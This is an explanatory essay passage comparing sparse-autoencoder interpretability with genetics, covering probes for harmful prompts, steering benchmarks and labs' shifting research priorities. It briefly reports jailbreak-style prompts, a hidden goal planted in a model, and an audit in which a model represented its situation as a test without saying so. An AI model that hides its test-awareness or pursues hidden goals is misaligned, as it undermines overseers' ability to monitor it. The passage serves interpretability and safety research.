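A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values, just as a polygenic score is a weighted sum of allele counts. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe requires no dictionary of features, and it may use any information in the activations that helps separate the examples.

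In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could improve on this. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some with text added to get around the model's refusals. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which used different methods of getting around refusals. Some of the new prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction. The team expected a probe built from a few features to do better on the new prompts because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

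The opposite happened. The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (AUROC). The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 even on the new prompts. The best single feature did much worse, and a probe with about 20 features fitted the training data but lost accuracy on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On the new prompts, this raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from under 0.1% to about 5%, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

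This doesn't settle whether features match the network's own concepts. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do worse in this comparison. Smith and colleagues also gave the ordinary probe some help from the SAE. Only the harmless training set contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at telling the two classes apart. They removed such differences from the data before comparing the methods.

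In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks. They made the tasks difficult in ways that might favor an SAE, with few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For each task, they used held-out data to pick the best method, first from a set of ordinary classifiers and then from the same set plus SAE probes. SAE probes did best on some tasks, but adding them to the set did not consistently improve results. One SAE feature exposed many wrong labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but simpler methods could find such problems too.

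### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering models. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in the 9B model. The concepts were existing labels of SAE features, which should have favored the SAEs. For methods that need training, a language model wrote examples containing each concept, and these were combined with ordinary text to make 144 examples per concept.

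To test steering, they had the steered model respond to ten instructions. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1), or 1.2. They chose the strength of steering on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. These are the averages over the layers they tested:

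| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

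LoRA is an efficient way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The direction that best separates two sets of texts isn't necessarily one the model uses to generate text, just as a genetic score for schooling doesn't necessarily identify anything a drug could act on. The SAE's poor detection score came largely from its labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still hardly better than counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

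Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that better labels would make steering work better too. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, and matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that best fitted their pattern of activation. After screening out features with a low output score, they kept the 50 best matches per site. Steering came close to the LoRA result from AxBench on several sites, though it remained below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so a strong enough association between a feature and a tag often predicted the effect of steering with that feature.

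Jørgensen and Hansen gave SAEs an important advantage by starting with the features that had the clearest matches, whereas AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method can produce it. Their results show that a dictionary contains some features that work well for steering, which is useful to someone exploring a model. But a developer who needs to control one particular behavior may find no suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products.

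### Programs and circuits

Because so many genes affect a typical trait, geneticists increasingly study programs, which are groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together as a cell carries out some task. Perturb-seq lets them do this on a large scale. Researchers take many cells, reduce the activity of a different gene in each, and then measure the activity of the other genes. This reveals which genes regulate which programs, without relying on natural genetic variation.

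Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, combined such an experiment with burden tests for three traits of red blood cells. The experiment covered nearly 10,000 genes in a line of leukemia cells that resemble the precursors of red blood cells. In simplified form, they treated a gene's effect on a trait as a sum over programs:

effect of gene on trait ≈ Σ (effect of gene on program × effect of program on trait)

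Suppose that disabling a gene raises program A by 0.5 and lowers program B by 0.2, and that each unit of A raises the trait by 2 and each unit of B raises it by 1. Disabling the gene is then predicted to raise the trait by 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.8. Researchers can use such calculations to reduce a long list of genes to a much shorter list of programs, with a direction of effect for each gene. They can also test the programs as a route from the omnigenic model's peripheral genes to the trait. This approach requires the right cells, though, and while blood is unusually convenient, nobody has an equally good stand-in for the developing human brain.

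Circuits are the nearest counterpart in networks. Anthropic's study of harmful intent, for instance, examined how the refusal feature interacted with other features. An attention head decides how much one token draws on another by comparing a vector from each. Refusal features in one vector and harm features in the other combined to lower the score of the correct answer, so the heads that would normally pick it out attended to other tokens. The refusal feature had a large effect because of its place in this group, and a label such as "refusal" would not have revealed the mechanism. For features, the nearest equivalent of Perturb-seq is the set of trials used to build the linear model for canceling the side effects of steering.

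### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of the tests that SAEs lost began with a concept the researchers could already name. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) think this explains the conflicting results. (Three of them also developed the theory of atomic features.) They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are especially good at revealing unknown ones. Training a probe requires examples of a concept, which researchers can collect only if they have already thought of it. Similarly, GWAS found regions of the genome that no candidate gene researcher would have proposed.

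The question marks in DeepMind's training data are a small example of such a discovery. DeepMind's team also credits SAEs with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and with helping researchers uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model.

In June 2026 Anthropic called SAEs a valuable tool for characterizing safety-relevant behavior, but an unwieldy one, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Its researchers therefore averaged the activations over each turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, the open model Qwen 2.5 7B gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary SAE features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the new SAE's most active feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

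Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the two kinds of feature. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the averaged features and 95% of the time from ordinary features, which often contain specific words from the text. But it preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. These results support using SAEs as a source of hypotheses. They don't show that the model being studied uses the features, and the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues are a reminder that plausible descriptions are easy to produce.

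Dictionaries also have competition as discovery tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those with other tools.

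A description of this kind can combine any number of concepts, so nobody has to decide where one feature ends and the next begins. But the training doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings by other methods, much as geneticists follow up a GWAS hit.

### The laboratories change course

Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind would give SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless. They were persuaded less by any single probing result than by how few tasks anyone had found where SAEs clearly beat a good alternative. If SAEs were a major advance, they reasoned, such tasks should have been easy to find.

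In December 2025 the team went further and replaced complete reverse-engineering as its main goal with what it called pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable task to stand in for it. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for anything else. It also cited persistent reconstruction error and self-repair among its reasons for thinking that a full explanation was far off.

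Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favored work that could help with safety within 18 months. He conceded that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, but said that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Tools of this kind already contribute to the monitors Anthropic runs on its models, though he does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

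Much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write may reveal less, and the company has real incidents of misbehavior to investigate. Those reasons would hold even if every feature matched one concept, so the change of priorities is weaker evidence against the one-to-one map than DeepMind's experiments are.

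### The dispute over full explanation

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that the original goal was a mistake, because a model with a vast number of parameters may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. People who study weather or minds don't begin with individual molecules or neurons, and the essay argues that AI researchers should likewise start from large-scale patterns. It recommends representation engineering, which looks for directions that correspond to broad concepts such as honesty and uses them to monitor or control a model.

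The history of polygenic traits supports their doubts about a short and complete explanation, but it gives less support to the idea that working from the parts upward is futile, since researchers found PCSK9 that way. Their alternative has a mixed record too. AxBench tested a method from the 2023 paper on representation engineering, which Hendrycks co-wrote. The method scored 0.127 for steering, below the SAE's 0.165, and 0.712 for detection, only just above an SAE feature chosen by its label. Simply subtracting average activations, a similar approach, did considerably better.

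Others still want the full explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* builds on OpenAI's sparse models, in which most weights are zero, and suggests that better measures of interpretability could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might also connect a sparse model to an existing one and use it to explain a narrow part of what the existing model does. DeepMind's team doubts that such methods will become efficient enough for the most capable models, but does not say that everyone should stop working on them.

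In late 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the 2020 work on curve detectors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition and never needed to replace neurons with a dictionary. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% are in models with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. It allows a neuron to have several modes, so it doesn't return to one unit per concept. One neuron, for example, mostly concerns Colorado but occasionally tornadoes.

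The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks about acquiring or working with Cammarata's company, Goodfire. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a sympathetic reply, notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures. It also repeats one of Goodfire's main results, that discarding the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9%. But as with an SAE's reconstruction error, a small average increase could hide something rare and dangerous.
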